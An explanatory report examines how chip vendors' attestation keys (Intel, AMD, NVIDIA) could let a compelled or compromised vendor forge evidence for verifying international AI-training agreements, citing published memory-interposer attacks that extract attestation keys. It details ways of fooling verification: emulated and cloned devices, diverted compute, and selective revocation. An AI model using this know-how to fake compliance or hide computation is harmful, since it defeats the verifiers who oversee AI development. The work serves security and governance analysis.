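# Attestation forgery by a compelled or compromised chip vendor

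## What does a chip's attestation prove, and to whom?

In attestation, a computer chip issues a signed statement, which a distant party can check, about its identity and the code loaded on it. This matters most in cloud computing, where customers run software on someone else's machines and cannot inspect them in person. Intel brought the necessary hardware to mass-market processors in 2015. AMD sells server processors with similar features, and NVIDIA built them into its H100, an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for the arithmetic of large AI models). *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the internet standards community's architecture for attestation, gives the example of a bank whose servers refuse to deal with any computer not known to be in a good state.

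Proposals for international agreements on AI would put attestation to a harder use. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would need a way to check the other, and a chip that signs a record of its own work looks like a good source of evidence. But every such record depends on a key that belongs to the chip's vendor, the company that designs the chip and certifies it as genuine, and the vendor usually has its headquarters in one of the two states.

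### Keys, certificates and measurements

A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message was signed with the private key and hasn't changed since. They can't tell from the signature who or what held the private key at the time.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. Certificates can form a chain, in which the vendor's root key (its top signing key) signs a certificate for a second key, which signs a certificate for the key inside each chip. A remote party then needs to store only the root key in advance, because it can follow the chain to any chip the vendor has made. Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements*, a draft that refines the 2023 architecture,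 explain that this scales better than loading a separate key for every device.

Whoever trusts the vendor's root key trusts every device the vendor certifies, including those it certifies in the future. Birkholz and colleagues describe a narrower option, in which the checking party stores the keys of specific devices and accepts no others. But it must first decide whether to trust each device, either by asking the manufacturer or by doing its own security analysis.

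Attestation also needs a compact way to identify code, so it uses a cryptographic hash function. This function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that yield the same string. The hash of a chip's loaded code or configuration is called a measurement. Whoever checks the attestation compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement they have been told to expect from approved software.

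Most proposals discussed below combine attestation with secrecy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a chip meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. The chip typically encrypts data before sending it to external memory and holds the keys in registers that no software can read, so an administrator with full control of the operating system sees only encrypted data. An outsider uses attestation to check that a particular program is running inside a TEE.

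### One attestation from start to finish

*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how attestation works on Intel's SGX, a TEE introduced in 2015. The party that wants assurance sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The protected program on the chip gathers facts about itself, including its measurement, and passes them to the quoting enclave, a protected program from Intel that has access to the chip's private attestation key. The quoting enclave confirms that the facts came from a program on the same chip and signs them. The signed message, which Intel calls a quote and other vendors call an attestation report, goes back to the party that asked.

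In SGX, the processor itself measures the protected program as it loads it, so the operating system, which SGX is designed not to trust, has no part in the measurement. Other forms of attestation cover a computer's whole start-up. A small program in permanent memory measures the next program before launching it, that program measures the one after, and so on up to the operating system and the application. Nothing measures the first program, so trust in it has to come from the vendor. In an example from Thaler and colleagues, a key in the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) signs the state of the operating system, a key in the hardware signs the state of the firmware, and a vendor key signs the description of the hardware. Trust in the whole chain therefore depends on the vendor's statement.

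With the report in hand, the checking party accepts it if three conditions hold. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies TEEs to the review of grant proposals, gives the same three:

1. The signature on the report is valid under the device's public key, and a chain of certificates connects that key to the vendor's root key.
2. The nonce in the report is the one the checking party sent, so the report cannot be an old one replayed.
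3. The measurement matches a trusted reference value.

Of the inputs to this list, the vendor supplies the certificates and normally the reference value for firmware as well. Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer typically fills both roles. For the application, two states could agree on the source code, compile it separately and compute the expected hash themselves, provided that the build process gives the same output every time. A suspicious party can therefore check the upper layers of software itself, but it mostly has to trust the vendor about the lower ones.

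### What a valid report establishes

Strictly, a valid report establishes only that, after the nonce was sent, its fields were signed with a key the vendor vouches for. The nonce dates only the signature, and as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the chip may have recorded the signed values long before, for instance at its last startup.

To conclude that this code is loaded on a genuine chip, the checking party must also assume that the private key exists only inside the chip and that the chip measures its code correctly. Cryptography cannot establish either assumption, because both depend on how the vendor designed the chip, how its factory handled the keys and what its firmware does.

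If the assumptions fail, the attestation report does not show that a physical chip exists, since software on an ordinary computer can also hold a private key and compute signatures. It also does not show where the chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a scheme in which an AI chip proves its rough location by responding quickly to servers around the world. The paper identifies protecting the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts the key can spoof the location. Nor does the attestation report show that the signed measurement is true, because a signature over a false measurement also passes the mathematical check.

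*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, stresses that even an accurate report from a real chip describes only a single protected environment at launch. The machine's operator could start a second environment beside it, running a different model, without changing the first report. By the post's rough calculation, an operator who diverted 1 per cent of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would have 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, it would take a little under four months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

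These gaps would be a problem for a verification scheme even if every vendor were trustworthy. They are a reason to collect reports from every chip in a facility and to count the chips.

### Attestation between rival states

Work on AI verification borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the state whose computing is under scrutiny, and the verifier is the rival state that checks it. (Standards documents also use "verifier" for the software that evaluates a report, but from here on it means the state.) The prover declares what its large data centres are doing, and the verifier wants evidence that the declaration is accurate and complete. But the best evidence is model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), training data and code, which the prover has strong reasons to keep from a rival.

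*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed treatment of verifying such agreements, divides the problem into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are missing from the declaration. The paper then sets out six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to accomplish all four tasks. One layer uses security features built into the AI chips, chiefly attestation.

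In outline, the on-chip layer would use secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, to ensure that each chip runs software that records its activity. The chip would sign "workload certificates" stating, for example, that a given model resulted from given code and data, or that a given model produced a given piece of text. The prover could not simply withhold an unfavourable certificate, because the system software is fixed. If the verifier wants to test a model, a TEE would run a test program on the prover's secret weights and release only a short result, perhaps a pass or a fail. For the last task, finding hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest chips that block non-compliant work, so that a hidden data centre would be of little use for breaking the rules.

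The on-chip layer is attractive because it has direct access to the code and data. With every other layer, verifiers have to infer what a chip did from its network traffic, its power draw or the people who work near it.

Baker and colleagues nonetheless judge that this layer faces severe security problems, including untrusted supply chains, which they consider a particular difficulty for verification between the United States and China. They mention extensive design disclosures and hardware inspection as possible answers. In a footnote they add that the power to approve a chip's system software, which normally belongs to the vendor, might move to a verifier the parties choose. That would help control which software a chip will run, but it would not stop the vendor from certifying a key that belongs to no chip.

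MIRI's researchers have become more suspicious. Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 that TEEs could let states evaluate each other's models while running only code that both had approved, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. In a post, Gloria Z is fairly hopeful about the technology. Companies already sell private AI services in which the customer's device checks an attestation before sending data, and a treaty auditor could do nearly the same check. But Gloria Z considers the vendors' role in creating and certifying chip keys the biggest open question, and thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

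Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper of June 2026, goes further and designs a system that does not depend on mutually trusted chips. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government acting together with all of its domestic companies. A vendor based in the prover's state is then part of the prover, and its attestation is the prover vouching for itself. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and relies instead on evidence such as tapped network traffic and repeated computation.

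The threat model is deliberately pessimistic but hard to dismiss. A Chinese verifier checking an American data centre full of NVIDIA chips would be relying on signatures that trace back to a key held by NVIDIA, which is subject to American law. Huawei has implemented or announced similar security features for its own AI chips, so an American verifier checking a Chinese data centre could face the same problem. If the vendor is on the verifier's side, the prover has to consider that the vendor could fabricate evidence of a breach.

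Commercial attestation mostly avoids the problem of vendor forgery because the vendor is neutral. A customer who distrusts a cloud company can reasonably trust Intel, which has little to gain from helping the cloud company cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates attestation through TEEs as still needing research before it could serve governance purposes. It describes a substantial though narrowing gap between today's commercial systems and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. Better protection against physical attack would narrow that gap further, but it would not make the vendor neutral in governance uses.

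### Compelled and compromised vendors

A false attestation could carry a vendor's signature either because the vendor's government compelled it to forge the attestation or because the vendor was compromised, meaning that an insider or intruder used its keys or signing process without its consent. The signature is equally valid in both cases, but the difference affects how long the forgery could last and who might expose it. A compromised vendor has an interest in finding the intruder, while a compelled one may have orders to stay silent.

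A compelled or compromised vendor could supply three kinds of false evidence. It could vouch for devices that do not exist by certifying a key held by software that imitates a physical chip. It could help produce reports of firmware that never ran, so that the measurement matches the approved version while the chip runs something else. Or it could issue a weakened security update, in which case the chip may report its firmware accurately, but the vendor has signed that firmware and listed it as approved despite a flaw it put there.

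The fake device is the simplest of these to trace. Someone generates a pair of keys on an ordinary laptop, and the vendor signs a certificate for the public one. When the verifier sends a nonce, the laptop puts it in a report with whatever measurement the verifier expects, and signs the report. The certificate chain leads to the root key, the nonce is correct and the measurement matches, so all three conditions hold. Anyone who can certify a key can therefore produce a valid report without a chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that factories must guard the path by which public keys reach the certifying authority, in case an attacker gets its own key endorsed. That precaution protects the vendor from outsiders, but it doesn't protect a rival state from the vendor.

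## Which keys and device secrets does a chip vendor hold?

A vendor could forge attestations with either of two kinds of secret. Its signing keys let it issue a device certificate, which normally certifies the key inside a chip, for any key it chooses. It may also hold copies of device secrets, the unique values inside chips from which they derive their own keys. With a copy, the vendor can compute a chip's private key and sign as that chip, without issuing a new certificate that somebody might notice.

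Every vendor has signing keys, which it uses to certify its chips. It is harder to learn whether a vendor also keeps device secrets. *Intel SGX Explained*, an independent analysis by Costan and Devadas, describes the manufacturer's certificate as a statement that only the trusted hardware has the attestation key. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), however, the vendor can endorse the attestation key because it knows that key or the secret behind it. Intel's own documents largely support Sakurai's account.

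### Intel's two root keys

Every Intel processor with SGX contains two random 128-bit secrets, the root provisioning key and the root seal key. The factory writes them into fuses, on-chip storage that can be written only once. *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder* (Jackson, 2017), a master's dissertation on SGX, describes how Intel makes them. Intel generates the root provisioning key in a hardware security module, a device that creates and guards keys, at an offline site called the Intel Key Generation Facility. It keeps a database of all the keys it makes there, and sends the keys to its factories and values computed from them to its online servers. The root seal key comes from a separate process, and Intel promises not to keep it after production.

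The root provisioning key lets a processor prove to Intel that it is genuine, and Intel can check the proof because it holds a copy of the key. The root seal key lets protected programs encrypt data for storage on the machine's disk, which Intel calls sealing. Intel does not need a copy of the root seal key for this.

On a server with one processor, a signed report comes about in four steps:

1. As it starts up, the processor combines the root provisioning key with its security version number, a counter that rises when Intel fixes a security flaw.
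2. A protected program from Intel, the provisioning certification enclave, uses the result to obtain a signing key. Intel calls this the provisioning certification key (the certification key, for short) and issues a device certificate for its public half.
3. The quoting enclave creates an attestation key, and the certification enclave signs it with the certification key.
4. The quoting enclave signs reports with the attestation key.

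Step 1 uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If N is the highest possible version number and the processor is at version v, the processor applies the function N − v times to the root provisioning key. A processor at version 5 can get the key for version 4 by applying the function once more, but a thief who has the key for version 4 can't work out the key for version 5. Each security update therefore gives the processor a new certification key, and Intel has to issue a new certificate for that key.

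Intel does not need to know the attestation key. Jackson explains that in the original SGX scheme, the processor generated this key at random and Intel signed a disguised form of it without seeing the key. This corrects an early version of Costan and Devadas's paper, which assumed that Intel's servers generated and saved these keys. The correction matters for privacy but not much for forgery, because whoever has a chip's certification key can certify a different attestation key, and reports signed with that new key will trace back to the same chip.

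### Does the certification key depend on one root key or both?

Intel can recompute the certification key for any chip if that key depends only on the root provisioning key, but not if it also depends on the root seal key and Intel really does erase the root seal key.

Published accounts disagree about how Intel's SGX certification key is derived. A 2024 German news report, heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, describes it as derived from both root keys. Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) write instead, in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, that it derives from the root provisioning key. According to them, Intel stores a copy of that root key and uses its knowledge of the fuses to derive the certification key and issue the certificate.

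Intel's processor manual supports the engineers' account. Lebbink, in *EGETKEY*, reproduces the manual's May 2018 entry for the instruction that supplies protected programs with keys. The entry lists the ingredients of each type of key. For the provisioning key, the seal fuses count as zero, so the root seal key plays no part. A value that the machine's owner can set also counts as zero. The remaining ingredients are identities, version numbers and settings, none of them secret from Intel. The entry doesn't mention the certification key, which Intel's software computes afterwards, but it does show that the processor can supply a key of the sort the engineers describe. Jackson reads the manual the same way and explains that Intel left out the root seal key so that it could calculate a genuine processor's provisioning key in advance.

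The manual also lists a provisioning seal key, which does include the seal fuses. The similar name may have caused the confusion. According to the article, Intel no longer provides documentation on the root provisioning key. The article's diagram of the key hierarchy comes from a 2020 document by Microsoft France.

Intel's certificate service is another reason to side with the engineers. According to Intel, a customer can request certificates for a single-processor machine by supplying the chip's identifier and version numbers, without prior registration. To issue a certificate for a security version released after the chip was sold, Intel has to compute the new public key without the chip's help. For keys of this type, computing the public key from the root secret requires computing the private key first.

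Intel can recompute the certification key of any single-processor SGX machine, as its own engineers explain. Their explanation is far simpler than the news report's. If the report were right, Intel could run this service only if it had kept the root seal key, contrary to its promise, or if its factories had recorded public keys for every future version.

### Who else could obtain Intel's device secrets?

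The 2024 article was about Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under United States sanctions, who had obtained one of these secrets without Intel's help. He read the root provisioning key out of a low-cost Intel Celeron from a line discontinued years earlier, and reported that the root seal key was compromised too. He had physical access to the machine and used flaws that Intel says have had patches since 2017. Intel dismissed the result as irrelevant to current servers, and heise online found its arguments reasonable. Each chip has its own root keys, so these keys would let an attacker imitate only that obsolete processor.

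TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that Sakurai describes, is a more practical threat to current servers. The attacker places a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the traffic can use the repetitions to extract secrets. Intel's SGX and its newer TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, keep the attestation key in main memory, so the attacker can steal the key and sign false reports. Under an AI agreement, the prover would own the machines and could work on them undisturbed, so it might be able to copy a chip's key even if the vendor refused to help.

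Intel does not need the root seal key to forge an attestation, because it can already sign in a chip's name without it. In a support article, Intel responds to a customer who could not validate how the key stays private from the processor's manufacturer. Intel says that it generates the key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces from its systems. This implies that the key spends some time on those systems, and the reply gives the customer no way to confirm that Intel removes it. If Intel broke this promise, the data that protected programs had sealed would be at risk.

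### Intel's certificates and online services

Intel (2020) specifies a certificate chain that starts with a self-signed root certificate, valid until the end of 2049. The root key signs certificates for two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor machines and one for multiprocessor machines, and each authority signs the device certificates in its class. A device certificate is valid for about seven years and covers the certification key for a single security version, so one chip has several certificates over its life. Each device certificate also contains an identifier for the chip or platform and the version numbers of its security components.

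Besides the device certificate, a verifier needs revocation lists, data on which security versions are current, and the identity of the approved quoting enclave, all of which Intel says its online certification service supplies. Johnson and colleagues explain that cloud companies usually download the certificates in bulk and serve them from a local copy, so individual servers don't contact Intel while they run. This reduces traffic to Intel and keeps it from seeing each use, but the verifier still relies on Intel's signatures.

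The same arrangements cover TDX. *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, a seminar paper by Christer and Rezabek from the Technical University of Munich, explains that a special SGX enclave signs the TDX reports. Intel says all its products with TDX support this form of attestation. A verifier who accepts TDX reports therefore depends on the SGX keys and certificates as well.

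### Servers with several processors

Many data-centre servers have two or more processors, and the operating system moves programs between them, so the processors must share a single identity. Johnson and colleagues describe Intel's solution, in which the processors agree on a new set of random platform keys when an operator assembles and starts the machine. Each processor encrypts its own copy with its hardware key, and the machine saves the encrypted copies in flash memory.

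The platform keys originate in the customer's building, not in Intel's factory, but Intel obtains them in order to certify the key that the machine will derive from them. It receives them in a registration file, the platform manifest. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that the file contains the platform keys, encrypted for the registration service, and a signature from each processor. The service checks the signatures against a database of processors that Intel has certified, then computes the public certification key from the platform keys and issues the certificate. Until then, the machine can run SGX programs but can't attest to anyone outside.

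Whether Intel keeps the platform keys depends on how the operator registers. In direct registration, the operator sends the manifest to the registration service, which stores the keys in encrypted form but can decrypt them. In indirect registration, the operator includes the manifest in each request for a certificate, and Intel says that it discards the platform keys as soon as it derives the certification key. The "Cached Keys" field in the device certificate records which policy applies, and the operator can't change the policy without generating new platform keys.

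A cautious verifier could insist on indirect registration and check the certificate field. If Intel is honest, this would reduce the number of secrets in its database. But Intel fills in the field itself, and the certificate would look the same if Intel had kept a copy of the keys. Intel also receives fresh platform keys after security updates that raise the version number, which Intel says generally happen no more than twice a year, and it would have to discard those keys every time.

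In principle, the operator could register with an authority other than Intel. Intel's design ties each set of platform keys to one registration authority, but a machine can move to another by generating new keys. A treaty body could therefore run its own authority and receive the platform keys instead of Intel. But it would need Intel's certificates to tell genuine processors from fake ones because, according to Intel, the authority checks each processor against a database of hardware key certificates. Intel could still add a processor that doesn't exist to that database.

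### AMD's chip keys and cloud keys

AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. A separate security processor on the chip signs the attestation reports, by default with the versioned chip endorsement key, which it derives from the chip's firmware versions and a secret unique to the chip. A firmware update therefore changes the key, much as it does at Intel. But AMD has no separate certification key. The chip signs reports directly with its endorsement key, so anyone with a copy of that key can sign whatever the chip could sign.

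AMD certifies these keys through a chain from its root key through an intermediate key to the individual chip. The verifier gets the chip's certificate from AMD's online key distribution service by supplying the chip's identifier and firmware versions. As with Intel's certificate service, AMD can issue a certificate for firmware released after the chip was sold, so it must be able to compute the chip's new key on its own. AMD therefore almost certainly keeps the chip secret or a value derived from it. This is inferred from how the service works rather than admitted by AMD, but it fits Sakurai's general statement about vendors.

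The alternative key, called the versioned loaded endorsement key, replaces the chip's own key on machines that belong to registered cloud companies. AMD's key distribution service manages a secret seed for each company and derives the key from it, so we don't have to infer that AMD has access to this key. According to Sakurai, the company requests a key for a particular machine, identified by its chip identifier and firmware versions, and installs it there. The firmware then signs reports with it.

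Sakurai sees an advantage in this arrangement because the certificate for a loaded key ties a report to a named cloud company, so an attacker with a machine in a private workshop can't pass it off as one in that company's guarded data centre. The arrangement doesn't protect against AMD itself. Christer and Rezabek confirm that the key distribution service maintains the seed, so the secret behind these reports exists on AMD's servers by design. Anyone who controlled the service could sign as a machine of any registered cloud company.

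### NVIDIA's chip keys and the processor beside them

NVIDIA's chips matter most for agreements on AI training because they do most of the computing. Each H100 has a unique private identity key in its fuses, and NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate chain runs from an NVIDIA root certificate through intermediate certificates to the individual chip's certificate. When software requests an attestation report, the chip supplies the chain with it. The verifier then checks NVIDIA's online services for revoked certificates and the expected firmware measurements.

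NVIDIA seems to have less practical need for copies of device secrets than Intel or AMD. The identity key in an NVIDIA chip stays the same when the firmware changes, and the chip can certify the key that signs its reports, so NVIDIA doesn't have to recompute anything after the sale. This makes it plausible that NVIDIA keeps no copies, but it could still have them, particularly if the factory creates the key outside the chip and then writes it in.

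An H100 report covers only the accelerator's own firmware and configuration. The program that directs the accelerator's work runs on an ordinary processor in the same server, so NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Software inside that virtual machine checks the accelerator's certificates and report, then opens an encrypted connection to it. The verifier must also check the processor's attestation to learn which training program is running.

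A rival state that checks NVIDIA hardware relies on two vendors. This limits the harm one dishonest company could do in commercial use. It helps much less between the United States and China, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California, and the US government could pressure all three.

### Which assurances can outsiders check?

A vendor's statements are easiest to believe when they make the vendor look more dangerous. Intel has no motive to falsely claim that it keeps a copy of the root provisioning keys, and its certificate service would be hard to explain without one. AMD's control of the cloud seeds is also part of the published design.

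Nobody outside Intel can check that it erases root seal keys or discards the platform keys it receives in indirect registration. An inspector could watch the procedure on a particular day, and Intel could submit to regular audits, but neither would prove that no copy had left the building. Outsiders also cannot verify any claim that a vendor allows only authorised staff to use its keys, or any claim by NVIDIA that identity keys exist only inside its chips.

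Researchers often set aside the risk of forgery by the vendor. Christer and Rezabek assume for their comparison that the manufacturer deserves full trust, and in Sakurai's design the vendor is one of the parties a verifier has to trust. Trusting the vendor is more reasonable for cloud customers than for a rival state.

The table shows who holds each secret and what the holder could do with it.

| Secret | Holder | What the holder could do |
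|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD or NVIDIA certificate-signing keys | The vendor | Certify a new device |
| Intel root provisioning key | The processor and Intel | Copy an existing device |
| Intel root seal key | The processor alone, if Intel erases its copy as promised | Neither, without other secrets |
| Intel platform keys, direct registration | The machine's processors and Intel | Copy an existing device |
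| Intel platform keys, indirect registration | The machine's processors, and Intel briefly, if it discards them as promised | Copy an existing device |
| AMD chip secret | The chip and almost certainly AMD | Copy an existing device |
| AMD seed for a cloud company | AMD | Copy devices that use that company's loaded keys |
| NVIDIA chip identity key | The chip, and NVIDIA if it keeps a copy | Copy an existing device |

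## Could a vendor make a device that does not exist pass as genuine?

A vendor could do this in two ways. It could certify a key for an emulated device, such as the laptop described earlier, which runs software that responds to the verifier as a chip would. It could also use its copy of a real chip's secret to sign as that chip, creating a cloned device that shares the real chip's already certified identity.

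Any vendor can make an emulated device pass as genuine, because every vendor has signing keys. Cloning a real device also requires that device's secrets. Intel keeps these secrets, AMD almost certainly does, and NVIDIA may or may not.

### What the forger writes and what the verifier checks

On a genuine chip, the hardware and its firmware fill in the attestation report and the machine's operator can't edit it, but on a forged device, whoever runs the software fills it in. The table shows how freely the forger can set each item and why the verifier's check still passes.

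| Item | Emulated device | Cloned device | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | New, signed by the vendor | The real chip's | The chain leads to the root key |
| Chip identifier | Any the vendor chooses | The real chip's | It matches the certificate |
| Security version numbers | Any | Any version whose key the vendor can compute | The vendor lists the chosen version as current |
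| Measurement | Any | Any | The forger copies the reference value |
| Settings, such as whether debugging is on | Any | Any | The forger enters the settings the verifier requires |
| Nonce | The verifier's | The verifier's | The forger copies it in before signing |

The nonce is the only item the verifier chooses. The measurement is not a harder obstacle, because the prover is supposed to be running the approved software and so has to know the reference values.

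Version numbers restrict outsiders more than vendors, because a thief with the key for an old firmware version can't sign as a newer one. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for testing AI models without exposing either the model or the test, relies on this restriction, arguing that a machine cannot misreport its version and that a verifier can refuse any version below a chosen minimum.

The protection lasts only while the secret behind the keys stays inside the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts this secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the secret, including a vendor that kept a copy, can compute the key for any firmware version, even one the chip has never run.

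The vendor also supplies the data on revoked certificates and current firmware versions, and often the checking software. *TrustMee* (2026), which proposes a new way to distribute such software, gives Intel's libraries as an example of vendor-supplied software. Independent projects also write tools for AMD's chips. A rival state would probably write its own checking software, but that software would still accept the forgery, because the signatures are valid and every field contains what the verifier expects.

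### What the nonce leaves open

Nobody can predict the nonce, so a signature over it shows when the signing happened, but not where or on what hardware. An ordinary laptop can sign thousands of times a second, so it could answer almost immediately for hundreds of emulated devices, each with its own key and certificate.

The verifier sees only that a number went into the declared data centre and a signed report came out, so the site could have forwarded the number to a chip in another city. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and anyone can start it on a privately owned Intel server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the resulting report looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

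Forwarding to a distant chip requires no forgery, so a prover could do it without the vendor's help. But the distant chip would have to keep running the approved firmware to sign the approved measurement, and that firmware might record or restrict its work. With a clone, a software copy of the chip signs the expected reports from the declared building, while the real chip runs whatever the prover likes somewhere else. Even a scheme that locates chips by their response time would place the clone in the declared building.

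### Forged reports that verifiers accepted

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes the experiment closest to an emulated device. The experiment used a program that imitates a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip that many computers use for attestation. The program generated a new key, which the experimenters registered as trusted with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison then evaluated the program's reports and issued signed results, as it would for a physical chip. The experiment ran on a single workstation and involved no attack.

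Registering the key served the same purpose as a vendor's certificate for a commercial chip. The paper repeatedly warns that the emulation offers no hardware guarantee, and the warning is necessary because the verifier can check only for a trusted key. The paper also reports a gap in how Veraison's reference schemes for these chips check the nonce, so a state would have to test its own software before relying on even the freshness check.

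Outside researchers don't have the signing keys of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, so their forgeries against commercial chips began with a key taken from a real chip. In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin recovered the attestation key from an Intel desktop processor with the latest security updates, using a flaw that let other software on the machine read protected data. They concluded that this key was the only difference between a genuine SGX chip and a simulator with no protection.

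To demonstrate this, they forged a report with the text "This enclave should not be trusted" in the measurement field, which should hold a hash. Intel's attestation server returned the status "OK". The server had checked the signature, but the customer was responsible for comparing the measurement with a reference value. A customer who did so would have rejected this report, but a forger could pass that check too by writing the expected hash in the field.

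Van Schaik and colleagues also took a second computer, which couldn't pass Intel's attestation because of a problem with its graphics processor, and made it pass as the first. One stolen key could pass as many machines, because Intel's scheme at the time had an anonymous mode in which a signature showed only that it came from some member of a group of millions of processors. A verifier counting anonymous reports could not tell how many chips had produced them. The researchers gave the example of a service that takes a majority vote among several SGX machines, where an attacker with one key could cast every vote. Intel did not recommend this mode by default, and the device certificates it uses for current servers identify individual machines.

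### The attacks of 2025

SGAxe exploited a flaw that Intel could address with an update, which it planned for June 2020. The attacks published in autumn 2025, including TEE.fail, exploit how server processors encrypt memory, and no update will fix that. They all use an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced the WireTap attack in September 2025. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory, an older generation that many servers still use. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The attack takes under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer's post. According to the same post, the researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network,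 a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret seed that its members share.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was even cheaper, with an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects memory traffic so that the attacker can reach protected data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it works against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either WireTap or Battering RAM to target SGX attestation keys.

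*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, followed in October and extended the approach to DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. The team again built its equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Reported attack times range from three to about 15 minutes.

Chuang and colleagues obtained the certification key of an Intel server that Intel rated "UpToDate", the best status a machine can have. With it they could certify attestation keys that no quoting enclave had created, then use those keys to sign any SGX or TDX report. The Ritual engineer's post describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate.

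Chuang and colleagues then attacked NVIDIA's confidential computing. They had already defeated the attestation of the virtual machine that checks the accelerator's report, so they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Their workloads passed NVIDIA attestation while running with no TEE protection. They didn't need NVIDIA's identity key, because the report was a genuine one from someone else's accelerator.

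In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel lists the affected platforms, including its Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that customers buy these features to resist.

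Both positions are reasonable for a cloud customer, who can rely on the cloud company's guards and locked doors. At the time, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Under a treaty, however, the guards work for the prover, so the verifier cannot rely on them in the same way.

These experiments did not use a vendor's signing keys, so nobody has publicly shown a vendor forging a device. But the attacks show that the verifier's checks can't distinguish a chip from software that holds the chip's key, and a vendor's forgery would face the same checks.

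### What a vendor has that these attackers lacked

The 2025 attacks required a working server of the right model, physical access to it and control of its operating system. A vendor needs none of these, because it can certify a key it has just generated or compute a chip's key from a database.

A vendor can also create as many device identities as it wants by signing a certificate for each one with a plausible identifier. A key stolen with TEE.fail belongs to one machine, and a verifier would notice if thousands of reports carried the same identifier, so a thief would have to break into a hundred servers to imitate that many.

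Finally, the vendor decides which certificates to revoke. When Intel learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the certificate to its revocation list, and every verifier that consults the list will reject the thief's reports. A vendor that has forged a device can leave that device's certificate off the list. It could also put genuine chips on the list, which would make an honest prover's hardware appear compromised.

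Defences against thieves therefore don't work well against a vendor. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. A treaty could do something similar if inspectors recorded the identity of every chip in person. This would work against emulated devices, provided that the inspectors read each certificate from the chip itself and not from a list the site gave them. It would not work against clones, because they share the identities of real chips that passed inspection.

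Gloria Z mentions another option, physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's key from tiny random variations in its manufacture. If the vendor never learned the key, it couldn't clone the chip. But it could still generate a key on a laptop and sign a certificate identifying that key as belonging to a chip of the same type, so the technique would prevent only one of the two forgeries.

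*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that combines cryptography and AI, argues that outsiders can't rule out this sort of collusion, because nothing in the design of attestation would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations. The two could not necessarily read data inside a TEE that was already running, but they could add a "fake spy TEE" to a network, possibly without anyone noticing. If the network shares secrets among its members, the fake would receive them. Under a treaty, the fake would do harm just by being counted as a genuine device.

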